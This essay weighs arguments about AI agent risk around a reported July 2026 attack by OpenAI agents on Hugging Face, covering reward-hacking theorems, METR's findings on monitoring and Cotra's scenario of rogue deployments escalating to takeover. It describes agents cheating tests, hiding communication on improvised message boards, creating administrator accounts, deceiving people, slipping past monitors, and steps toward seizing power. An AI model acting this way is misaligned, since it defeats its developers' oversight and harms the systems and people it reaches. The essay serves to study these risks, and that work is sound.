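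Some failures of software agents are easy to trace, such as a deleted customer database, but others are not. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI took days to realise that the agents were its own. Kapoor and Narayanan now want laws that make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and standards for how those companies organise their safety work. This is a reasonable repair to the argument, but it means that caution, which was supposed to follow from the way organisations normally behave, now depends partly on laws that do not yet exist.

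Slow adoption still fairly describes medicine and aviation, where a regulator can keep a product off the market. The essay did not apply that description to armed forces, since it explicitly excluded military AI. *AI is not normal technology* also objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, that doesn't make it the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. Railways spread slowly too, but they could not search for passwords, as a software agent can.

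### Finding the failure before fixing it

People can only repair a failure they know about. In early July, OpenAI repaired the weakness its engineers knew about in the package service, but within days agents had found a different one, along with a new way to leave each other notes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, complained more generally in Fortune (2026) that researchers had long expected such behaviour and that the best of them still don't know how to prevent it.

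Kapoor and Narayanan mention several other failures that came to light only in late August and September, including one in which OpenAI's agents tried to upload malicious software to a public repository. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) sees this delay as the main weakness in the response since July. AI companies quickly locked down their systems, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do.

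Kapoor and Narayanan find some encouragement in the same events. They argue that agents' bad behaviour became obvious while the agents were still "far from causing serious harm" and poor at covering their tracks, and that the public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. If harmful abilities develop gradually, society can learn from a series of failures it survives. The July attack fits this description well. It took up some weeks of work at two companies, and OpenAI retired the model and rewrote its rules for responding to alerts.

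These lessons hold only as long as agents remain clumsy. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, so the attack shows that defenders can catch agents that aren't hiding, but it is much weaker evidence that they can catch agents that are. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and argue that defenders have the advantage because they can inspect a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to watch it. They may be right, but OpenAI could do both in July and still learned about the attack from a separate break-in.

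The expectation that agent failures can be repaired holds when people can see the failure and undo the damage, as they can with nearly all the agent failures on record. It doesn't hold when the first visible sign of a failure is irreversible harm, and it doesn't refute the broader claim that no series of fixes could cover everything a very capable agent might try.

### The distance from a break-in to extinction

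The last part of the argument is the strongest. Nothing in July came close to threatening human survival. Even if the intrusions had wiped every machine at Hugging Face, the result would have been a disaster for one company and an expensive nuisance for its customers. Ivezic (2026), in *How a Misaligned AI Would Take Power*, takes the threat to human survival seriously but still places the July intrusions on only the first rung of the ladder toward it. In Ivezic's account, alignment determines whether an AI system would try to take power and security determines whether it could succeed, so defenders can work on security even if nobody learns how to give agents reliably good aims.

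A long list of necessary steps is reassuring only if the barriers to them are independent. If five barriers each stop nine attempts in ten and fail independently, one attempt in 100,000 gets through. If a single weakness opens all five, as many as one in ten could get through. In July, a package service meant to help keep agents off the internet also gave them a way to talk to each other, so their separation from the internet and from each other failed in one place. OpenAI now says that companies need several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another.

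People also need time to interrupt a failing agent. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that superhuman speed matters in few real tasks, and that people can build narrow automated tools for those. Security now looks like one of those tasks, since the July agents needed only hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. Human extinction would presumably take much longer, which leaves more chances to stop it, but the most useful chances may come in the first few hours.

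Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today would reveal whether one will break out in the next decade.

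They also name ways their optimism could prove wrong. A company might become so dominant that its agents run almost every consumer device, and a single failure could then destroy data across the world. A little-known company's agent might also escape and copy itself. They call for power to be spread more widely to prevent such dominance. Against an escaped agent, they rely on stronger security and hardened infrastructure, the same defences that protect against criminals.

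In the July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added the broader condition that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past. This could happen, for instance, through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory milestone would transform the world overnight. If such a break did happen, agents could gain new abilities faster than institutions learned from their mistakes, and much of the case that failures can be repaired depends on institutions learning first.

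## The view that harm grows with competence

Institutions can learn from an agent's failures as long as the agent fails clumsily. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), published in March, four months before the Hugging Face attack, argues that the main danger comes from competent agents. In its model, an agent that knows nothing about the world does almost no harm, while an extremely capable agent with a slightly wrong aim tends to cause a catastrophe. The paper's central theorem concerns how much a designer would have to tell such an agent about human preferences to make it safe.

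### How a measure goes wrong

Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they train agents on something simpler that they can measure, such as the number of tests a program passes. An agent reward hacks when it exploits the difference between that measure and what the developers care about, as the July agents were trying to do with their test.

The same thing happens without any AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth imagines a university department that judges its research by counting publications. The research improves at first, but then the staff start publishing variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, an article on similar cases in biology and society, uses the term "proxy failure" for the general pattern, in which pursuing a goal through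 an imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse measure of the goal.

Marklund and colleagues accept that most published examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But a small error in the objective can have a large effect. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent receives a large reward, M, for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The designers set every reward correctly except one, mistakenly assigning M/20 to an intermediate state on the way to the goal. The agent then maximizes its reward by staying in that intermediate state and collecting M/20 forever.

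The size of the loss depends on how far the neglected features can fall. Neth describes a case where people value happiness and beauty equally, resources are limited, and an optimiser maximises only happiness. If the world starts with 3 units of each, the optimiser ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss. If the world starts with 2 units of each, the same outcome is a slight improvement. The damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. Neth uses the example against an earlier theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which guarantees a large loss only if some neglected feature can fall low enough. Software also has lower limits, such as a backup that no agent can reach.

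### An agent that looks after a power grid

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical utility company with a coding agent that develops and maintains the software managing its energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps the service it had under human management. If the agent acts at random, there may be minor disruptions, but it would need skill even to write a change that the engineers would accept, let alone one that did serious damage.

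Now suppose the company rewards the agent for few outages and for code that passes periodic simulations of performance and risk. Both measures are sensible, and a moderately good agent would improve its score by repairing faults. A much better agent would have more options. To extend the example, it might refuse new customers, or cut off the districts with the oldest cables so that their failures no longer counted. It might also find a way to keep engineers out because their changes sometimes cause outages. None of this requires malice, and locking the engineers out permanently would take great skill.

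The example is more convincing about the skilled agent than about the clumsy one. Random changes do little harm in the example because engineers review the code. An agent with direct access to the controls can act without anyone accepting its work, and the Amazon agent behind the thirteen-hour outage was not superintelligent. Accidents can also spread between connected systems even when no agent has a wrong aim. Competence may add a new danger, but that doesn't show that less competent agents are safe.

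### What the theorem measures

The *true reward* is the score, between −1 and 1, that the designer would give each possible outcome if they could write their preferences down. An outcome is the whole history of what the agent observes, including prompts, data and logs. The *proxy reward* is the score the agent actually maximises. Marklund and colleagues call both objectives "consequentialist" because they score outcomes and ignore how the agent produced them. Their theorem doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

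Two reference values define the room for disaster. The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward an agent can get while knowing nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. The paper's example is a robot run by an untrained neural network, which falls over and stays down. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average true reward a supremely capable agent can produce by maximising an aim unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot with a random aim might change the world beyond recognition. The spread, σ̄, is the standard deviation of the true reward under such an agent. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where V̄ and σ̄ are both close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher.

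Average performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below the *safety threshold*, V†, which can be set anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to the contemporary value. A "catastrophe" in this sense need not involve mass deaths, since a minor setback would qualify if a designer set the threshold just under the contemporary value.

The word "catastrophic" has its ordinary meaning here only if V̄ is far below the contemporary value, which requires an agent that can reach things people depend on. If the agent ran on an isolated machine with nothing valuable within reach, even a bizarre aim would change the world little, and V̄ would be nearly as high as the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume the agent has the power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to withhold.

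In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) revised their definition of catastrophe in a second paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. An early version of their March paper measured catastrophe by what a fully competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They now consider this problematic because it depends on "nonobvious facts about the environment". They instead use the value of a history of the world that has no connection to anybody's wishes. In the building game Minecraft, for instance, a world with every block chosen at random would almost certainly contain no city. They grade a failure by how far it moves the value from what was expected without the agent towards this level, so a robot that knocks over a vase barely registers and one that destroys a whole city registers fully. The definition no longer assumes anything about what a misdirected agent would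 do, so it can't show that such an agent would push the world that far.

The last quantity in the theorem is an outcome's *attainability*, which is the chance that the best possible plan for producing that outcome would succeed, averaged over all the ways the world might be.

### The theorem and why it holds

Theorem 1 in Marklund and colleagues gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must carry if the agent's average performance is to reach V†:

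(1 / highest attainability) × KL(Bern(V†) || Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2))

Bern(p) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability p. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two coins are. For coins with probabilities p and q, it equals p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

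Marklund and colleagues explain the KL factor with a toy case in which there are finitely many outcomes, each safe or unsafe independently of the rest. If one outcome in 1,024 is safe, identifying a safe one takes 10 bits, because each yes-or-no answer halves the number of candidates and ten halvings reduce 1,024 to 1. The rarer the safe outcomes, the more bits it takes. When they are very rare, the KL factor is roughly V† times that number of bits.

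The attainability factor arises because the designer has to fix the proxy before the agent finds out what it can achieve. If the designer puts only one safe outcome at the top of the ranking, that outcome will probably be impossible, and the agent will pursue the next-highest-scoring outcome it can reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs about a million safe outcomes at the top. Knowing that one outcome is safe doesn't help identify another, so the designer has to identify each separately, and the two factors multiply.

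The general proof works the same way. Attainability limits how often any single outcome can occur, so the agent's average performance can't exceed the average true reward of the outcomes at the top of the proxy's ranking. For that average to reach V†, those outcomes must be much better than ones picked blindly, which requires information about the true reward.

### How many bits

Suppose V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and the highest attainability is one in a million. The KL factor is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying this by a million gives 2.33 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most phone photos.

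Storage is cheap, but information about what people want has to come from people. One common way to collect it is to ask them which of two results they prefer, and each answer supplies at most one bit. At ten seconds an answer, one person would need a little over three working years to supply 2.33 million bits (290 kilobytes), which any AI company can afford. The theorem gives a minimum, so it doesn't rule out that an agent with this much information would be safe, but the agent might still need more.

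The same calculation with other values, keeping V† at 0.5 and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, gives:

| Highest attainability | V̄ + σ̄/2 | Minimum information | One person's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01 | 5 bits | Under a minute |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 290 kilobytes | 3 years |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1.1 megabytes | 12 years |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 290 megabytes | 3,200 years |
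| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 | 290 gigabytes | 3.2 million years |

The bound depends almost entirely on attainability. Making V̄ + σ̄/2 ten thousand times smaller only about quadruples the bound, because the bound depends on it logarithmically, while making attainability a thousand times smaller multiplies the bound by a thousand. A very rich company could hire 3,200 people for a year, but not 3.2 million, so with these numbers the cost becomes prohibitive at an attainability somewhere between one in a billion and one in a trillion. That threshold would be lower if the company also drew on books and conversations, which already contain a great deal about what people want.

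Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases lie far beyond any such line. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. Both numbers are guesses, and the paper contains no measurement of either. With the KL factor from the example, the line would reach even a million terabytes only if the highest attainability were about one in 3.4 billion billion.

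The guess of terabytes is the less reliable of the two. In the toy case, the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. For that factor alone to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would need nearly five trillion zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit. That is possible if almost every outcome is noise with exactly zero value to the designer. But if the results of unrelated aims have true rewards with a standard deviation of just 0.001, the KL factor can't exceed about 4.5 bits when V† is 0.5. The theorem then yields an astronomical figure only if attainability is astronomically low.

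### Outcomes that resemble each other

Attainability is easily that low if an outcome is an exact record of everything the agent observes. Two years that differ only by a millisecond in the timing of one log entry are then different outcomes, and Theorem 1 assumes that the designer's opinion of one reveals nothing about their opinion of the other. No designer's preferences are like that, because someone who is pleased with a year of steady electricity doesn't care whether a log entry arrives a millisecond later.

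Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, and their Theorem 2 allows an extreme form of generalisation by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but attainability now means the agent's chance of reaching any outcome in the group, which can be much higher than its chance of reaching one particular outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to help much in practice. They reason that if similar outcomes are equally attainable, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the plan must still cover millions or billions of cases.

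That step is hard to accept. It works if the records in a group are either all possible or all impossible, but an exact record is usually impossible for reasons that don't affect similar records, such as a customer phoning a second later than expected. An agent that can't produce one particular record of a quiet year on the grid can probably produce one of the trillions of others. If the group is "a quiet year", its attainability might be one in two, and the minimum falls to the five bits in the table's top row.

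A defender of the theorem could reply that such a broad group doesn't have a single true reward, since some years are quiet because the agent has locked the engineers out. Separating those years from the good ones takes narrower groups, which are harder to hit. Much therefore depends on whether human preferences divide the future into thousands of groups or trillions, and the theorem can't be used to determine which.

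Theorems 1 and 2 also assume that the range of outcomes an agent could bring about is unrelated to what the designer wants, but in practice the two are connected. The November paper by Marklund and colleagues itself gives the example of oxygen, which people want because they evolved on Earth, where it is available. Engineers likewise build power grids so that good outcomes are easy to reach and some terrible ones are physically impossible. Such surroundings would give an agent some help in reaching good outcomes even if its proxy were poor.

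### An agent that knows everything

The agent in the theorem knows exactly how the world would respond to every plan and picks the plan with the highest proxy reward. No existing agent comes close to this. The July agents needed skill to attack Hugging Face, but they would have had no reason to attack it if they had understood their test perfectly.

The theorem compares only total ignorance with total knowledge, so it doesn't show whether harm rises steadily between them or where today's agents fall in that range. A somewhat more capable agent might be safer than its predecessor because it makes fewer mistakes, even if a far more capable one would be more dangerous.

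Today's agents may not be maximisers. According to Marklund and colleagues, developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results), stop before the system has fully optimised its score, and then freeze it for use. A frozen system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective. It might still behave as if it were, and they call this an important question for future work. According to the paper's abstract, its results apply to any objective from modern industrial development, but this leaves open how the resulting agents behave. Neth notes that philosophers dispute whether AI systems can be modelled as maximisers.

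In experiments reported in *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split AI models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies when the same model repeats a task. A competent system with a wrong aim should go wrong in the same way each time. Larger models' errors were more consistent in some experiments and less consistent in others, so the researchers doubt that scale alone will remove the inconsistency. They expect AI to cause occasional industrial accidents through unpredictable behaviour, and think consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely.

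The inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues observed counts against applying the theorem to the near future, though less strongly than it did when their study came out in January. The July agents kept working towards one unwanted aim for days, and OpenAI had deliberately trained most of them to persist. Developers have commercial reasons to remove the inconsistency, and as they reduce it, real agents become somewhat more like the one in the theorem.

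### Possible failures and likely ones

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the March paper. In the closest comparable work, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) reach an alarming conclusion through a different argument. They imagine researchers who test an agent's values before letting it optimise the world, and ask whether catastrophic values could pass the test.

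Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, which have four possible settings between them. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. An agent could agree with people exactly on the first three but value the crash at 1. It would be right about three of the four settings and would still choose the crash. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so a test strict enough to exclude every such agent soon becomes impractical. They also prove that no test of this kind is strict enough in a continuous world, because a catastrophic set of values can match human values almost everywhere but have a thin spike of high value at the worst possible state.

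But a value system that is sensible except for a strong attachment to train crashes would be a strange result of training. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They have shown that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned with humanity.

The theorem in the March paper is stronger in this respect because it concerns average performance across everything the designer might want, rather than the behavior of one unusual agent. But it assumes that different outcomes have unrelated rewards, so a proxy can capture only what the designer specifies.

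*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could destroy civilisation, makes the broader objection that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe. The danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. An agent that can only rename photographs needs a far less complete account of human values than one that runs a power grid.

### Weaker agents and aims that change

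Marklund and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to limit how capable the agent becomes, which they support with a result they call Goldilocks' Law, the paper's Theorem 3. For any information budget, however small, there is a proxy that fits the budget and a degree of "optimization pressure" at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The agent in this version pays a penalty for straying from what it would do if it knew nothing, and less pressure means a heavier penalty. (The theorem also requires that some of the best uninformed plans turn out better than others.)

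The proof uses a proxy that can be mostly random noise with a trace of the true reward. An agent that optimizes this proxy weakly makes better choices on average because of that trace, but one that optimizes it strongly chooses whatever the noise favours.

Theorem 3 is of limited use to developers. It guarantees some improvement over the contemporary value, but the improvement could be minute, and there is no method for finding the right pressure. Developers already use rough versions of the idea when they stop training early or keep a model close to the one they started from. Cross and colleagues favour a related design called a quantilizer, which might pick at random from the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the best one. Competition discourages developers from using any of these methods, because each gives up some of what the agent could have achieved.

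The other remedy is to keep correcting the aim while the agent works. Marklund and colleagues suggest that people could comment on the agent's actions, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up some preferences from its surroundings. This removes the theorem's most demanding requirement, because the designer no longer has to rank millions of outcomes that will never come up. If one reachable outcome in a hundred is safe, an agent that described its options one at a time and asked about each would need about a hundred answers on average to find a safe one, whereas the fixed proxy in the earlier example needed at least 2.33 million bits.

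The benefit of continual correction depends on the agent describing its options honestly and waiting for the answers. Cross and colleagues worry that an agent designed to maximise its score could try to get around a correction, because the correction would lower the score it is pursuing. Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the question of when continual correction would prevent a catastrophe.

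## The view that a failure could spread through an AI company to a takeover

Correcting an agent's aim while it works depends on people staying in charge of the company that makes the corrections. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks they could lose control. In an essay in the last week of August 2026, she argued that misaligned agents could gain a foothold inside an AI company, spread as the company came to rely on AI, and eventually hold power over governments. She answered readers' questions with a longer explanation on 30 August.

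She wrote that, compared with the reward hacking that was public six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She also thought that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company.

Cotra's first judgement compares July with the typical case from early 2026, in which a single agent edited a test or read an answer file. By July, more than a thousand agents were working together on projects that outlasted individual runs. She puts July past the midpoint between those early cases and a takeover, judging by the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived. This is an impression and does not mean that the chance of a takeover is 50%. The second half of the distance may be far harder than the first. Ivezic, who also takes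 the danger seriously, put the same events on the lowest rung of the ladder.

### From a foothold to hard power

A rogue deployment is a set of agents running inside an organisation without its authorisation or knowledge. OpenAI had launched every agent in the July collective, each with a task and a limited budget, so the collective was not a rogue deployment. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the attack, Cotra argues that those limits gave the agents a strong reason to create one. They had to persuade one another to risk their own tasks for an experiment, whereas extra agents with no tasks of their own could have run the experiments full time. She believes the agents she studied lacked the permissions to launch others, but that the ones that broke into OpenAI's research network on 19 July may have had them.

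Her scenario starts with perhaps 100 to 10,000 such agents, using a share of the company's computing power too small for anyone to notice. AI companies finish new models every few weeks, and the rogue agents could try to recruit each one, or tamper with its training if they had deep enough access. The group would become more capable with every recruit, even if the original agents never improved.

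Meanwhile the company keeps handing work to AI, including security and monitoring, because its rivals are doing the same. If the rogue agents had compromised the systems taking over security and monitoring, they could gradually gain control of the company and the development of its future models. Governments and armed forces would by then depend on the company's products, and the agents could use that dependence to seize control of weapons and other physical force.

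Cotra describes in some detail how a foothold might grow, but she says much less about how control of an AI company becomes control of an army. In the interview, she expects countries to need AI strategists, drones and robots to keep up with their rivals. That explains why armed forces might depend on AI, but not why they would buy all of it from one supplier or keep no way to switch it off.

Her six-month forecast applies only to the first step, though some readers took it as her date for the takeover itself. It concerns what agents could do, whether or not any of them try, and it assumes that AI companies don't dramatically improve their security. If February passes with no rogue deployment on record, the forecast could still have been right.

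### How a failure gets into the next model

An agent that helps to build AI can introduce mistakes into the tasks, grading or data used to train the next model, which may then help to build the one after. By contrast, a bug that an agent leaves in payroll software stays there until someone fixes it.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in attempts that scored well, whether that was a good solution or a cheat that the grader missed. When OpenAI reviewed the training behind the July attack, it found several cheats that had earned rewards. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a page that offered no way to set the time, so it took full control of the machine and changed the time.

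The improvised message boards have a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a tool it provides, and believes some of them kept trying to work together when they didn't have the tool. Training occasionally rewarded this. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first notes were up, and OpenAI thinks the rewards for improvised communication probably made it more likely to use a message board in July. This is the closest recorded case to rogue agents shaping a newer model, although there is no sign that any agent intended to do so.

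A failure can also pass from one model to another without training. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used what earlier agents had left behind to break back into OpenAI's systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next model, though its later training was different. Such leftovers are comparatively easy to deal with because staff can delete them. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They had no equivalent way to remove a habit from the research model, so the company withdrew it and every model derived from it.

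It is still uncertain how much the notes in May contributed to the attack in July. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the training without the notes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, shortly after OpenAI admitted its involvement, METR called for outsiders to have the access needed for this kind of research, including experiments that remove part of the training data and measure the effect. The later investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not their training. OpenAI has since locked the model away, which Cotra considers a loss to science.

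Cotra wants companies to remove the faulty tasks, because punishing cheating is less reliable. If a company discards only the cheating its monitor catches, training still rewards the rest. After enough rounds, the company may have a model that still cheats at least as often, but less visibly.

### How much of the work agents already do

Cotra's argument depends on AI companies handing over a large part of their research to AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. According to a Chinese news report on the figures, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude was at least a collaborator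 in more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own.

Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories, some nested within others. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. A company's model rating its own contribution isn't ideal evidence, but a modest bias can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months unless the bias also changed.

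OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates, which don't measure the share of work they do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs (79%) and much less often at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). The 79% matters for Cotra's argument because an agent monitoring a new model's training could catch a problem there or let it through.

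People at OpenAI still choose research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

Supervision is worth less if the supervisors know only what the agents tell them. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the people in a fully automated AI company to a board of directors whose company is made up entirely of AI systems. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group. The testimony quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher still at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

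According to Anthropic's figures, people already review very little of what its agents do. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated system blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they took effect. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the 50 most serious. Nobody could read all 100,000, so it is sensible to sort them by machine, but a reviewer's chance of seeing the most important ones then depends on how well the machine sorts them.

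### What METR found inside four companies

METR had studied rogue deployments before the July attack, in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how the companies used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the study, in which METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

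METR measured the agents' abilities with six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When results were easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need to survive for long.

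METR also sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for some weeks and play the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would be very hard for current models, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems, and monitors can read it. Monitors that read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost at once.

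METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

Cotra's August forecast is therefore a smaller step than it seems. METR already thought a minimal deployment was plausible in early 2026, and she was predicting one that could stay hidden and survive. The July attack partly tested METR's conclusions, which held up reasonably well. OpenAI stopped the agents once it started a serious investigation, but it had none under way for most of July. Even after one began, staff took more than a week to find the last version of the research model still running. That delay suggests that a large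 AI company may not have a complete list of what it is running.

The motive part of METR's conclusion rests largely on *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its collection of 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent went beyond what the user wanted) and for deception. Twenty-five involved some of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

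The collection shows what agents sometimes do, but not how often they do it. METR picked 18 of the incidents from its own tests because they were the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published safety documents, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from anonymous companies. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR can't rule out far worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

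METR's reassurance also holds only while agents are poor at stealth and their reasoning stays readable. Kokotajlo told senators in September that monitoring was already becoming harder. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. The companies may not know when agents cross the line that Cotra is worried about.

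### From a test score to power

One objection is that the July agents were trying to pass a test, which gave them no reason to seize power. "Was this really running amok? No," the security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American. METR's wider study similarly found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish them, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

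Cotra replies that computing power, credentials and freedom from interference are useful for almost any aim, including cheating on a test. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. The July agents gathered general-purpose resources and shared them between projects. They might well have launched helpers too if one of them had found an easy way.

That makes a foothold plausible, but it doesn't explain why the agents would maintain a deployment created to help with a test once the test is over. Cotra suggests that this behavior would evolve, as rogue agents passed instructions and habits to their successors and the ones that kept the deployment running survived. There is a little evidence for this. The agent that founded the message board handed its notes to a successor, and a different model later built on what the group had left behind. But as far as the published accounts show, these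 agents were still trying to beat tests. This is the weakest step in the argument, because nobody has seen a group of agents go from cheating on a test to preserving itself for its own sake.

Another objection is that the July agents made little effort to deceive people, which Cotra calls one of the most comforting facts about the attack. OpenAI also found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. Cotra's explanation is that the agents had found a paper describing an automated check, so they tried to fool that kind of check. She thinks they would probably have tried as hard to fool people if the paper had described human reviewers. That is a reasonable guess about systems that can hold a sophisticated conversation about human relationships, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it while the company withholds the model.

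Other agents have deceived people. More than half of METR's 44 incidents involved deception. In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online during its tests. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a great deal of deception in these actions, and Moody's (2026) *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* notes that some of the agents invented human identities. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old wiki and posed as its administrator. These cases show that agents are willing to deceive people, but not that they could fool an employer's security team for months, which is much harder than fooling a stranger for an afternoon.

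### Five links

The last objection is that a takeover may be unlikely because all five steps in Cotra's scenario must happen: AI systems gain a hidden foothold, they recruit newer models, the company comes to depend on the compromised systems, governments do too, and the systems seize hard power. If the steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is about 3%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 1 in 3,000.

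The links may well be correlated, though. Suppose there is a 50% chance that agents' abilities outrun people's means of controlling them, and that each link has a 90% chance of holding if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. Each link still has a 50% chance overall, but all five links hold 59% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. The average is about 30%, nearly ten times the figure for independent links.

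| How the links are related | Each link alone | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 3% |
| Loosely tied (70% in the bad case, 30% in the good) | 50% | 9% |
| Closely tied (90% in the bad case, 10% in the good) | 50% | 30% |
| All hold or all fail | 50% | 50% |
| Independent | 20% | 0.03% |
| Closely tied (80% in a bad case with a one-in-five chance, 5% otherwise) | 20% | 7% |

All these probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The table shows only that two people could agree on the probability of every link and still disagree tenfold, or even two hundredfold, on the probability of the whole chain. If the links were independent, better agents would also make the whole chain more likely. Raising the probability of each link from 50% to 80% would raise the chain's from 3% to 33%.

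The early links seem closely tied because the same few models would be involved in all of them. One company's model may write the research code, monitor the training runs and read the transcripts when something goes wrong. Cotra and the other investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading, and she admits that they had no real protection against it deliberately misleading them. In the same interview, the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that copies of one model tend to make the same decisions. If one copy joins a conspiracy, the copy checking its work may join too.

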